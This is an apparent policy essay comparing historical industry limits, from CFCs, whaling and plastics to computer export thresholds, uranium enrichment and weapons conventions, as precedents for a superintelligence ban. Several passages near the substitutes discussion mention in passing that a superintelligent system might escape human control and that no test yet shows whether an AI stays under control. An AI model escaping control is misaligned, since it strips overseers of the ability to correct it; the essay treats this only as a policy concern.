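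Two things changed the negotiations in the mid-1980s. In 1985 scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. American companies also faced possible regulation at home. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, had sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for not acting on its own finding that CFCs were dangerous, and the settlement required the agency to decide on domestic limits. NRDC's *Clean Air Warrior* argues that this gave the Reagan administration a reason to want a treaty, since otherwise the law would restrict only American companies. NRDC has an interest in crediting its own lawsuit, but Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), who studied DuPont's role, also list the threat of domestic regulation among the causes.

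At Montreal the Americans wanted a 95% cut and the Europeans wanted a freeze, and they settled on a 50% cut. The original treaty, published officially in Britain as HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), caps each member's production and consumption at a percentage of its 1986 level. Members tightened the schedule in London in 1990 and again in Copenhagen in 1992. The consolidated treaty, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, contains the final dates for rich countries.

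| Cap on the main CFCs, as a share of 1986 | Montreal, 1987 | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | July 1989 | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| 80% | July 1993 | Dropped | – |
| 50% | July 1998 | 1995 | Dropped |
| 25% | – | – | 1994 |
| 15% | – | 1997 | Dropped |
| Zero | No date | 2000 | 1996 |

A voting rule let members move this quickly. If they failed to reach consensus, two-thirds of them could tighten the limits for everyone, as long as those in favour accounted for at least half of the members' total consumption. National parliaments did not have to ratify the new dates.

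### Why DuPont changed its position

DuPont changed its position in stages. In 1986 it supported an international limit on CFC emissions while still denying any imminent hazard. When three senators asked it to stop making CFCs altogether, its chairman, Richard Heckert, refused in a letter of 4 March 1988, which the campaign paper *Du Pont* quotes. He wrote that the science did not point to a need for dramatic cuts. Later that month a panel of scientists reported ozone losses over the Northern Hemisphere as well. According to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*, DuPont announced three weeks after its refusal that it would stop making CFCs as substitutes became available. A company statement summarised in *Du Pont's position on CFCs* gave the turn of the century as the target.

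DuPont kept resisting faster cuts. In January 1990 it testified that ending CFCs by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects such industry predictions. Less than two years later, the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Accelerate CFC Phase-Out* (1991) reported that the company would phase out its own CFCs by 1996. Legislators should probably discount an industry's forecasts of the harm a cap would do, although DuPont may have believed its warning in 1990.

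DuPont's interests had shifted along with the science. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that CFCs were becoming less profitable, that DuPont had already identified promising alternatives, and that international rules offered it and a few other producers new and more profitable markets. CFCs also brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue. Sunstein adds that the company wanted as many countries as possible in the treaty so that production would not move to countries outside it. European officials suspected that the Americans had secretly developed substitutes and were pushing for a treaty to sell them. ICI had led the resistance in Europe, but by 1990 it too saw a commercial opportunity in the replacements, and the European Community began pressing for a complete phase-out.

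Governments capped CFCs before substitutes were ready, and the cap gave companies a reason to finish developing them. When DuPont promised to leave the CFC business, its officials said that replacements for the key uses, mainly refrigeration, were at least five years away. The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes* reported that users were worried because nothing yet matched the efficiency and durability of CFCs. One user hoped the treaty's cuts would stop at 50%. Large customers helped by promising to reduce their use. The Los Angeles Times' *4 Major Firms Agree to Cut or End Release of Ozone-Depleting CFCs* reported that Nissan promised to remove CFCs from its car air conditioners by 1993 and that AT&T promised to halve its use by 1991.

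The economist Scott Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, thinks the treaty sustained this process. Members took advice from a technical panel whose experts worked in or closely with the industries concerned. Once the panel had identified an alternative, members could phase out the old chemical, and companies that expected this had a reason to look for the next alternative. The process repeated in 2016, when members agreed to cut hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a major replacement for CFCs that spares the ozone layer but is a strong greenhouse gas.

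### Exemptions, money and trade

Members could exempt uses that they agreed were essential. The best-known exemption was for asthma inhalers, which relied on CFCs to propel the drug until manufacturers had tested replacements and regulators had approved them. The treaty worked much more slowly when the people affected had no good substitute, even with the same voting rule and trade penalties. It required rich countries to stop using methyl bromide, a pesticide, by 2005, except for critical uses. American strawberry and tomato growers said that nothing else cleaned the soil as well, and the United States won permission to use more than a third of its 1991 amount in 2005. Growers kept getting exemptions for another decade.

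Poorer countries had a different complaint. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced more than 90% of its CFCs. The original treaty gave developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of CFCs per person a ten-year delay and a vague promise of help. In 1990 members turned that promise into a fund through which rich countries pay poorer countries' extra costs of complying. Sunstein puts its initial size at $400 million, and Barrett says contributions had passed $2.5 billion by 2009. China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992. Factories in rich countries could keep making limited amounts of CFCs for developing countries until 2010.

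Countries that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol faced trade restrictions. Members had to ban CFC imports from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. From 1993, members could no longer subtract exports to non-members when calculating their own consumption, so those exports counted toward their consumption limits. The treaty also provided for bans on products containing CFCs and possibly on products made with them, though experts later judged the second ban impractical. Non-members that met the treaty's limits and reported their data could keep trading.

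Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that these rules enforced themselves because members would have gained by carrying out their threat to restrict trade. Without trade restrictions, they risked leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to places or firms that the restriction does not cover. Countries believed the threat, and by Barrett's account members never had to act on it. The fund also made it fairer to penalise poorer countries for staying out, because it left them no worse off inside the treaty than if there had been no treaty.

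### What the treaty was worth to the United States

Sunstein doubts that clever design explains most of the difference between treaties. He compares Montreal with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set limits on rich countries' greenhouse gas emissions and which the United States never ratified. His figures are estimates that officials or prominent economists made at the time, in billions of 1985 dollars for Montreal and billions of 1990 dollars for Kyoto.

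| | Estimated benefit to the US | Estimated cost to the US |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, with other countries | 3,575 | 21 |
| The same cuts by the US alone | 1,373 | 21 |
| Kyoto Protocol, with other countries | 12 | 325 |
| The same cuts by the US alone | 0 | 325 |

The estimated benefits of the ozone treaty came mainly from a forecast that depletion would kill more than five million Americans through skin cancer by 2165. Sunstein accepts that the EPA may have had a motive to make the treaty look good, and he cares more about what officials believed than about whether they were right. Even if the EPA had overstated the benefits a hundredfold, they would still have exceeded the costs. A study by Reagan's economic advisers reached a similar conclusion and settled the argument inside his administration. On Kyoto, the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that would seriously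 harm the American economy or set no limits for developing countries.

Sunstein's explanation partly overlaps with the one about substitutes, because the cost could be as low as $21 billion only if companies could replace CFCs cheaply, which they did for even less than the EPA expected. Without substitute refrigerants, the cost would have been closer to that of giving up refrigeration.

Barrett agrees ozone was the easier problem but thinks Kyoto's design made things worse. A country that missed its Kyoto target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the following period. But it could refuse any burdensome target for that period, and the treaty had no trade penalty to prevent this.

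A ban on superintelligence shares features with both treaties. Someone who accepts even a modest chance of human extinction will think the benefits of a ban are enormous, as the benefits of protecting ozone were. But scientists largely agreed about ozone by 1988, while AI experts disagree widely. The United States also stood to gain from cutting CFCs by itself, at least for some decades. It would gain much less from stopping its own AI companies if foreign ones could build the same system a little later.

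Sunstein reports that emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals fell by more than 95% under the Montreal Protocol, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition around 2040. Cheating came late and on a limited scale. In 2018 researchers found, using air samples from monitoring stations, that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising for several years. The Daily Climate's *Ozone and alcohol* describes how the clues pointed to China, where small foam factories had apparently gone back to CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Emissions dropped again after the discovery.

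### Whaling

Whaling was a much older industry, and its regulator was far weaker. Around 1960, whalers killed more than 60,000 whales a year, and about twenty factory ships worked the Antarctic, each with its own catching boats. They mainly produced oil for margarine and soap, though people in Japan also ate the meat. The whaling nations had set up the International Whaling Commission under a 1946 convention, which aimed to conserve whales and so "make possible the orderly development of the whaling industry".

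The commission capped the yearly Antarctic catch at 16,000 "blue whale units". Based on oil yield, one blue whale counted the same as two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. Crews could fill the limit with whichever species they found, including the rarest. For years the limit was not divided among countries, so every company raced to catch as much as possible before the season closed. Scientists warned during the 1950s that the limit was too high. When the commission considered cuts, Norway and the Netherlands left for a time, and for two seasons the commission set no overall limit. It lowered the limit to 10,000 units for the 1963–64 season, but the fleets could find only about 8,400, so the limit did not restrict the catch.

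The companies had financial reasons to overhunt. A whale population grows by a few per cent a year at best, so an owner who caught the whales now and invested the money elsewhere could earn more than one who waited. Each company also knew that any whale it spared might go to a competitor. The Soviet Union secretly ignored the limits and left nearly 180,000 whales out of its reports over three decades. The Antarctic blue whale population fell from more than 200,000 to a few hundred.

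Most of the whaling industry had gone by the time governments voted for a ban in 1982. Britain sold its last Antarctic fleet in 1963, the Netherlands left the following year, and Norway's factory ships made their last Antarctic voyage in 1967–68. Whales had become scarce, and vegetable oils were a cheaper substitute for whale oil. By 1982 only Japan and the Soviet Union still sent factory fleets to the Antarctic, mostly for minke whales, a small species that earlier whalers had ignored.

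The commission's membership had also changed. Many new members had never hunted whales or had stopped, and in July 1982 they supplied the three-quarters majority needed for a moratorium. Twenty-five states voted to set commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season, seven voted against and five abstained. Members promised to review the moratorium by 1990 and have kept it in place ever since.

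The 1946 convention lets a member exempt itself from a decision by objecting within 90 days. Norway, Japan, the Soviet Union and Peru all objected. The United States then threatened to cut Japan's access to fish in American waters, which was worth many times more than its whaling, and Japan agreed to withdraw its objection. But the convention lets governments license whaling for research, and in 1987 Japan began a research hunt in the Antarctic and sold the meat. The International Court of Justice ruled in 2014 that the programme, as Japan ran it, was not for scientific research. Japan left the commission in 2019 and now hunts commercially in its own waters. Norway kept its objection and resumed commercial whaling in 1993.

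Whalers have killed several tens of thousands of whales since the moratorium began, but the yearly commercial catch has fallen from more than 10,000 in the early 1980s to around a thousand or fewer, and several species are recovering. The moratorium explains some of this decline, since minke whales were still common enough to hunt, but the industry had already ruined itself by the time the moratorium began. National pride and a dislike of foreign instruction can also sustain resistance to a ban after the profits have gone. Whaling in Japan has depended on subsidies and sells to a small and shrinking market, yet Japan left the commission rather than give up whaling.

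While whaling was strong, the states that profited from it set the catch limits and could leave if they disliked them. Opponents of whaling won when the industry was nearly finished. AI companies are still growing, so the earlier period is the more worrying precedent for anyone who hopes to cap AI.

### The plastics treaty talks

Plastics are economically closer to AI, because production is large and rising, and governments expect much of the profit to come later. The world made about 460 million tonnes of plastic in 2019, roughly twice as much as in 2000, and on present trends will make more than 700 million tonnes in 2040. International trade in plastics is worth over $1 trillion a year.

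In March 2022, governments meeting in Nairobi agreed to write a binding treaty on plastic pollution by the end of 2024. The treaty was to address the "full life cycle" of plastic. Some governments took this to include how much plastic companies make, but others did not.

Norway and Rwanda led a coalition of states that wanted to reduce plastic production. They argued that the world recycles less than a tenth of its plastic waste, and that collection will never catch up while output keeps growing. A cap would also be easier to check than waste rules, since a limited number of large plants make the raw polymers while waste escapes from millions of places. Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iran and other oil and gas producers wanted a treaty about waste. They saw litter as the problem and plastic itself as useful for keeping food fresh, making vehicles lighter and supplying hospitals. They also had a commercial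 reason, because they expect plastics and other petrochemicals to be among the few uses of oil that keep growing as cars switch to electricity.

In late 2024, at treaty talks in Busan, South Korea, more than 100 countries supported Panama's proposal for a global target to reduce plastic production. Members would have chosen the number only after the treaty took effect, but producers still would not accept the proposal. The United States briefly signalled support for production limits under President Biden but opposed them under President Trump.

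The talks resumed in Geneva on 5 August 2025. Eight days later the chair, Luis Vayas Valdivieso of Ecuador, circulated a draft with no article on production, and dozens of countries rejected it. Early on 15 August he circulated a second draft, which described current levels of production and consumption as unsustainable but still set no limit. Governments could not agree to use that text either, and the meeting ended without a treaty. They had never settled whether they could vote when consensus failed, so a few producing countries could block what a majority wanted.

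Vayas resigned that autumn. In February 2026, governments met for a day and elected Julio Cordano of Chile to replace him. Cordano turned to informal talks before another full negotiation. At the end of 2026, there is still no treaty or cap on production.

### Do substitutes explain the difference?

When a government caps or stops production, customers need a substitute for the product, and producers need something else to sell. For CFCs, the same new chemicals met both needs. In whaling, only the customers had a substitute. Margarine factories switched to vegetable oil, but whaling companies could not use their factory ships to produce it, and they resisted until most of them closed or moved into other business. Glass, paper and metal can replace some plastic, though often at greater weight or cost, and polymer companies generally do not make any of these materials.

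Some of the best evidence comes from differences within each industry. American chemical companies lost little from an international ban on CFCs in spray cans because their own government had already banned them, and ICI began supporting restrictions when it saw a market for replacements. Farmers who relied on methyl bromide kept using it for years. In the plastics talks, consumer-goods companies such as Unilever and Nestlé supported common global rules, including bans on some problematic products. These companies buy plastic and can redesign their packaging, but an oil company cannot redesign a petrochemical plant in the same way.

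Still, the cases also differed in other ways. CFCs were a small business inside large companies, while plastics matter to the whole economy of some states. The harm from ozone loss was frightening and fell on the countries that had to act. The decision rules also differed greatly: two-thirds of the Montreal members could tighten the limits for all, a whaling nation could opt out, and plastics producers had an effective veto. It's hard to say how much Montreal would have achieved under the rules of the plastics talks. But states accepted a strong voting rule for CFCs partly because they did not expect the outcome to ruin them.

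Limits on production can work even if producers have no substitute to sell, and a substitute alone is not enough. The whaling moratorium mostly held without one because so little of the industry was left. DuPont knew of promising substitute chemicals for years and acted only under pressure from scientists, courts and customers. But in these three cases, governments never imposed a strict cap on an industry that was still strong and had no comparable product to sell.

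### What could AI companies sell instead?

One candidate is the narrow AI that MIRI's draft would still allow, built for one kind of task, such as predicting protein shapes, driving a car or spotting fraudulent payments. Companies could build it with many of the same engineers and chips, and some narrow AI products are already large businesses. But people pay for chatbots and coding assistants largely because one system can do many different jobs. The boundary between narrow and general AI is also unclear. A drug-design system may improve by learning to reason about chemistry, then about experiments, then about research in general, and its owner would have reason to keep calling it narrow.

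Current models, which the proposed bans are meant to leave on the market, are a more obvious replacement because companies already sell them to the same customers. Businesses usually take years to reorganise around a new technology, so existing models could keep creating value long after developers stopped making them more capable. AI companies would compete on price, reliability and how well their models suit customers such as hospitals and law firms. This is an advantage over the CFC case, where the old product had to disappear.

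Investors may consider existing AI models a poor substitute for the better ones a freeze would rule out. DuPont was moving into newer chemicals with better margins, while an AI company under a freeze would be stuck with an ageing product. Competitors would reach the same limit, and unless the cap kept new entrants out, prices would fall toward the cost of running the models. The oil states in the plastics talks are also defending growth they only expect, and they have done so as stubbornly as if it were existing income.

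A more basic reason than profit margins to think nothing could replace superintelligence is that its useful property and its dangerous one look nearly identical. CFCs cool a refrigerator because of the temperatures at which they boil and condense, and they destroy ozone because they contain chlorine and last long enough to reach the stratosphere. Chemists could change the second property and keep the first. Margarine makers could replace whale oil with other fats. Plastic is harder to replace, because the durability that makes it useful also makes it last for centuries as litter. A system that can outthink every human researcher is valuable for the same ability that might let it escape control, and a weaker system without the danger also lacks most of what its backers are hoping for. Military planners, who want to be ahead of a rival, would be even harder to satisfy with something weaker.

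This argument gives good reason to doubt that chip-makers, investors and AI companies would accept a cap as calmly as DuPont eventually accepted the end of CFCs. It is weaker as a claim that customers would suffer, because they would keep the products they already have, including the AI models that hospitals use today. Customers would lose future benefits, such as cures that might have come sooner, but people rarely fight as hard for something they do not yet have as the companies that plan to sell it.

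The argument could also turn out to be wrong, because capability and danger may be separable if researchers learn to build very capable systems that reliably stay under human control. Such systems would be the true equivalent of the new refrigerants and would meet the 2025 Statement's safety condition. A company that had one before its competitors would share DuPont's interest in seeing the older kind banned. However, any competent laboratory could measure the chlorine in DuPont's gas, while no one yet has a comparable test for whether an AI system will stay under control.

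## Have governments held a technical limit inside an industry that kept growing?

Some rules let an industry grow freely and forbid its product only above a certain level or for a certain use. A power company may buy uranium enriched up to a set level, and a chemical company may make phosgene for plastics but not for weapons. These rules resemble a capability threshold for AI more closely than the caps on CFCs and whaling do, because companies can sell as much of their main product as they like. Governments have left a few of these limits unchanged for about half a century, but the United States raised its performance limit for exported computers almost a thousandfold in ten years.

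### The limit on exported computers

During the Cold War the United States and its allies kept advanced computers away from the Soviet bloc. In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main makers of supercomputers, also agreed to coordinate their sales to other countries. They worried most about weapons, because a country that has already tested nuclear bombs can use a fast computer to simulate explosions, so it needs fewer real tests and can hide its progress. American companies could build machines of any speed and sell them at home. They needed a licence only to export machines above a stated limit, which from 1996 depended on the buyer's country.

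The limit used a unit called MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. The operations were theoretical because exporters calculated from a machine's design how much arithmetic its processors could complete in a second, instead of timing the machine on real work. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, note that actual speed varied with the task. Officials wanted to limit a foreign laboratory's ability to design weapons, but that was hard to measure, so they used MTOPS as a proxy that was easier to measure.

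The table shows the main limits that applied to countries such as China and Russia.

| Date of announcement or effect | Civilian buyers | Military buyers |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 MTOPS | Same |
| 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Same |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | 2,000 MTOPS |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | 6,500 MTOPS |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | 12,500 MTOPS |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | Same |
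| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | Same |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | Same |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops (new unit) | Same |
| September 2016 | 12.5 weighted teraflops, up from 8.0 | Same |
| March 2023 | 70 weighted teraflops, up from 29 | Same |

By 2004 a new desktop computer ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second), thirty to sixty times the Commerce Department's 1992 threshold for a high-performance computer. If the government had kept that limit, exporters would have needed a licence for nearly every office computer they shipped, while factories in Asia sold similar ones without US approval.

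Officials therefore based each new limit on the computers about to go on sale. *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), describes how they chose the August 2000 limit. The fastest mass-market processor at the time was rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS. Manufacturers expected to release a 6,100 MTOPS chip that autumn and eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS early the next year. The president set the limit at 28,000 MTOPS.

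### Why the computer limit kept moving

Buyers could also get round the limit by linking machines together. The rules applied to individual computers, but engineers had already combined freely available parts into clusters that reached about 70,000 MTOPS. In 2000 GAO concluded that the controls were ineffective for this reason. But by 2002 a Defense Department analysis had found that a cluster could not do everything a single powerful machine could, and that year GAO criticised the government for letting China and Russia buy machines they had trouble building themselves. The State Department still thought clusters had made the controls unworkable. Clusters probably weakened the limit considerably without making it useless.

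More fundamentally, nobody could name a speed at which computers became dangerous. American engineers had designed the F-22, the country's most advanced fighter, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, and the designers of the first atomic bombs used slide rules. A 1998 study for the Commerce and Defense departments found 172 military uses that ran on computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS. In 2002, computers at or below the new limit of 190,000 MTOPS could meet 98% of the Defense Department's military computing needs. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), Defense officials told the agency that this limit was "driven by the market and what the administration believes it can control".

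The 1998 study, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer's *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, named three conditions for such controls to work. An important military problem must require a fast computer, a country of concern must have the skills to pursue that problem, and the computers must be controllable. The study concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker than before, because it was increasingly hard to identify a use that strongly met all three conditions. An earlier study from the same Stanford centre, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's *Building on the Basics* (1995), had already established that the government could not effectively control some computer exports, and its findings helped to shape the looser rules of 1996.

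Under industry pressure, the government raised the limit faster than the technology required. The increase to 190,000 MTOPS followed a letter from an exporters' coalition. Companies told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would reach the market in large numbers in early 2002, and that foreign competitors would win the sales if the limit stayed in place. The government named ten companies that it said would make such servers. When GAO contacted all ten that spring, only Unisys was making one, and some of the others had no plans to. Commerce officials had not commissioned a formal study of foreign supply, partly because they lacked resources. The Commerce Department maintained that its review had been thorough but gave GAO no market analysis to support this.

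The change also caused trouble with allies. More than thirty countries coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, where members set common limits by consensus. The United States raised its limit to 190,000 MTOPS while the other members stayed at 28,000, giving American exporters an advantage over the Japanese and European competitors they had said they feared.

Checking on buyers worked poorly too. Russia acquired 16 IBM computers by evading the licence rules and installed them at a nuclear weapons laboratory. Getting them moved to a commercial centre took two years of negotiation. China allowed no inspections of delivered computers until 1998 and afterwards decided when they could take place. By January 2002 American officials had a backlog of about 700 checks there, some on machines so old that they no longer needed a licence.

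Changing the unit did not stop the drift. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, explained in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) that MTOPS treated cheap, common processors as if they were as useful as specialised ones. The new formula counted only the high-precision arithmetic that scientific work needs, then multiplied the result by 0.9 for vector processors, which suited many military problems, and by 0.3 for other types. An ordinary machine with a peak of 2.5 trillion operations a second therefore scored 0.75 weighted teraflops, exactly the new limit. The formula was a better measure of what officials cared about, but processors of both kinds kept getting faster.

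By 2022 commercial database servers for banks and hospitals were close to exceeding an export limit of 29. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) that the member countries had raised the limit to 70 to leave room for "a few years' growth before another adjustment would be necessary". The Bureau expected the change not to affect the number of licence applications, since the limit was only keeping pace with the technology.

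Whether this record counts as failure depends on the aim. A limit that rises with the market can still keep a rival some distance behind the leader, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) describes the policy's first objective as denying adversaries only the highest-end machines. The government can also tighten controls when it sees more danger, as it has since 2018 by restricting China's access to advanced chips (Congressional Research Service, *U.S. Export Controls and China*). But a superintelligence ban is meant to stop anyone from reaching a certain level of capability, and a limit that moves up whenever the industry approaches it can't do that.

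### Uranium enrichment

The nuclear industry has had a much steadier threshold. Governments and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) classify uranium as highly enriched when at least 20% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. They use 20% because below that level a bomb would need an impractically large amount of uranium. Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment plants separate the two by spinning uranium gas in centrifuges. Most power reactors use fuel with 3% to 5% uranium-235, while bomb designers prefer about 90%.

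These figures are closer together than they look. A thousand atoms of natural uranium include seven of uranium-235. Removing 860 of the other atoms produces 5% fuel, removing 105 more brings the uranium to 20%, and removing another 27 brings it to nearly 90%. A plant that makes 5% fuel has already done about 70% of the centrifuge work needed to make weapons material, and at 20% it has done about 90%. A power company has no use for the remaining enrichment, but a government with an enrichment plant could complete it quickly.

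Inspection is meant to detect that step in time for other countries to respond. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA. Inspectors compare the plant's records with their own measurements, put seals on containers, and leave cameras running between visits. They also wipe surfaces with cloths, since a few particles can reveal that a plant has enriched uranium beyond its declared level. The agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb. It inspects materials more often if a state could turn them into a weapon quickly.

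Nuclear power companies generally tolerate inspections. An inspector can confirm how enriched a uranium sample is without learning centrifuge designs, and a country that refuses inspection has trouble buying fuel and reactors from abroad. World nuclear power output has grown roughly sevenfold since the mid-1970s without governments needing to raise the 20% enrichment limit.

Few civilian customers wanted uranium enriched above the limit. The main exceptions were research reactors and factories for medical isotopes, many of which used weapons-grade uranium supplied by the United States. In 1978 the US government began paying to develop less enriched fuels for them, and more than a hundred of these facilities have since converted or closed. This is an unusual case of governments reducing demand above a limit without changing the limit.

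Demand for fuel just below the limit is now growing. Several companies are designing smaller reactors that would use uranium enriched to almost 20%, which would let them refuel less often. In 2024 a group of scientists, including Richard Garwin, who had helped design the first hydrogen bomb, argued in the journal *Science* that several hundred kilograms of such fuel could make a usable weapon. They suggested a lower limit of perhaps 10% or 12% for ordinary commercial use. So even a limit based on physics partly reflects a judgement about how much material a bomb-maker could get, and a new market can make that judgement seem too lax.

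Governments have made most of the known attempts to get around the nuclear limits. After the first Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had secretly been trying to enrich uranium beside facilities they regularly visited, and the IAEA then sought wider access to undeclared sites. Pakistan never joined the treaty, but it built its enrichment programme on designs that A. Q. Khan had taken in the 1970s while working for a contractor to a European fuel company. The knowledge came from a legal industry and was used for an illegal purpose, although no company had sold anything above the limit.

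In 2015 Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and in 2021 Iran began enriching to 60%, a level with almost no civilian purpose. Inspectors reported this promptly, and by June 2025 they estimated that Iran had more than 400 kilograms at that level. Israel and the United States then bombed the enrichment sites, and Iran stopped inspectors from visiting them. Everyone could see what Iran was doing because the enrichment level remained a meaningful measure, but governments still did not agree on how to stop it.

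### Carter and reprocessing

Bombs can also be made from plutonium. Reactors produce it from uranium-238, and a reprocessing plant can dissolve the used fuel and separate the plutonium. In the early 1970s most experts expected reactors to need plutonium as fuel, because they thought uranium would run short. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

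On 7 April 1977 President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing of used nuclear fuel in the United States and hoped that other countries would follow. Investors had already spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, which never processed any used fuel. France and Britain continued reprocessing, and both signed contracts to reprocess fuel from Japan and West Germany. Britain approved a large new plant the following year. Carter could in principle have blocked Japan from reprocessing fuel that America had supplied, but within months he let it start its own pilot plant. An international study he had sponsored ended in 1980 without changing the main countries' plans.

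This was leakage, since customers who might have used an American plant sent their fuel to European ones. Britain eventually had about 140 tonnes of separated civil plutonium, enough for more than 15,000 bombs by the IAEA's measure, and no reactors to burn it in. American pressure worked better on countries that had not yet built anything. In 1976, before Carter took office, South Korea gave up a plan to buy a French reprocessing plant, and in 1978 France withdrew from a similar sale to Pakistan.

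President Reagan lifted the deferral in 1981, but no American company built a commercial reprocessing plant. Uranium had turned out to be plentiful, so new fuel cost less than recycled fuel. Utilities also knew that another president might cancel the business again. Britain closed its large plant in 2018 when the foreign orders ran out. Japan began building its own at Rokkasho in 1993 and has postponed the opening more than twenty times. Among America's allies, only France made reprocessing a lasting industry on a large commercial scale.

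Carter's policy cost the United States little, which is somewhat encouraging for advocates of a national AI ban, but he did not know that when he adopted it. If uranium had run short, American utilities would have been buying fuel services from France, and Congress would have received many complaints. A country that stops alone risks giving up a valuable product, and few people expect more capable AI to lose its market as plutonium did.

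### Chemicals that are legal for one purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 regulates an industry far larger than nuclear power. It defines a chemical weapon by purpose, because factories need many dangerous substances. Armies used phosgene as a weapon in the First World War, for example, and manufacturers now use millions of tonnes of it a year to make plastics. Under the treaty, toxic chemicals and the ingredients for making them count as weapons unless the holder intends them for a peaceful purpose and their type and quantity fit that purpose.

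A rule like this covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet, but inspectors can't see what a chemical is for. So the convention also lists chemicals and sets the quantities that determine what a company must report and when inspectors may come.

| List | Example | Peaceful use | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard gas | Almost none outside research and medicine | A country may hold no more than one tonne in total |
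| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Plants usually report above 1 tonne a year and face inspection above 10 |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | Plastics and pesticides | Plants report above 30 tonnes a year and face inspection above 200 |
| Other organic chemicals | Many industrial compounds | Very wide | Plants generally report above 200 tonnes a year and may face inspection |

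The quantities in the last three rows do not limit production. A company may make 10,000 tonnes of phosgene for peaceful purposes if it admits inspectors. The convention sets a hard cap only on chemicals in the first list, which have hardly any commercial demand, so the cap affects few companies. For all other chemicals it covers, the convention relies on reporting.

Chemical companies helped write these rules. Their trade associations in the United States, Europe, Japan and Australia advised the negotiators through the 1980s, and several companies opened working plants to trial inspections. The trials showed which records inspectors needed and which would reveal a manufacturing process. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, industry representatives from many countries publicly supported a ban, partly out of self-interest. Western companies had supplied equipment and ingredients for the chemical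 weapons that Iraq used against Iran, which embarrassed the industry, and executives preferred one predictable set of rules to export controls that varied by country.

Inspectors must give advance notice of routine visits, usually two to five days. They can spend up to four days at a plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals but only one day at most other plants. Managers may cover equipment unrelated to the inspection. The convention's agency, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, conducts about 240 industry inspections in a normal year.

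The convention also restricts trade with countries outside it, as the Montreal Protocol does. When opponents in the US Senate tried to stop ratification in 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the country stayed out. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26. But Congress then weakened the inspections with a law that lets the president refuse one on grounds of national security and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis. The industry could accept the treaty partly because governments tolerated the risk that a determined cheat might hide something.

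Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed all of the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons they declared, and the United States finished its share in 2023. But Syria used sarin and chlorine after joining. In 2018 someone poisoned a former Russian spy in England with Novichok, a nerve agent covered by the treaty's general definition but not on any of its lists, and Britain blamed the Russian state. Members added Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in 2019. The suspects in both cases were governments, and neither case arose from the commercial plants that inspectors spend most of their time visiting.

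### The biological protocol that failed

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also defines what it forbids by purpose, but it has no inspectors. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol that would have required certain laboratories and factories to submit declarations and accept visits to check them. The chair, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, produced a complete draft in spring 2001. On 25 July the American ambassador, Donald Mahley, rejected it. He argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. At the end of the year the United States tried to end the negotiations, and they never resumed.

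American drug companies had opposed routine visits for years. Their association, PhRMA, was willing to discuss investigations of a suspected violation but feared that routine visits would expose trade secrets and cast suspicion on innocent companies. These fears were better founded than they would have been at most chemical plants, because a drug company's most valuable possession may be a strain of bacteria it has spent years improving, and an inspector could carry it away on a swab. The draft also contained no threat to drug companies' trade comparable to the loss of $600 million in exports.

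Biological weapons are also harder to inspect for than chemical ones. Quantity limits work for chemicals because a militarily useful stockpile takes many tonnes, but a few vials of bacteria can grow into a dangerous amount within days. They can be grown in the same tanks that make vaccines, and workers can sterilise a tank before an inspector arrives. Supporters of the protocol replied that visits would still make cheating more awkward, since a government would need a cover story that matched its declarations.

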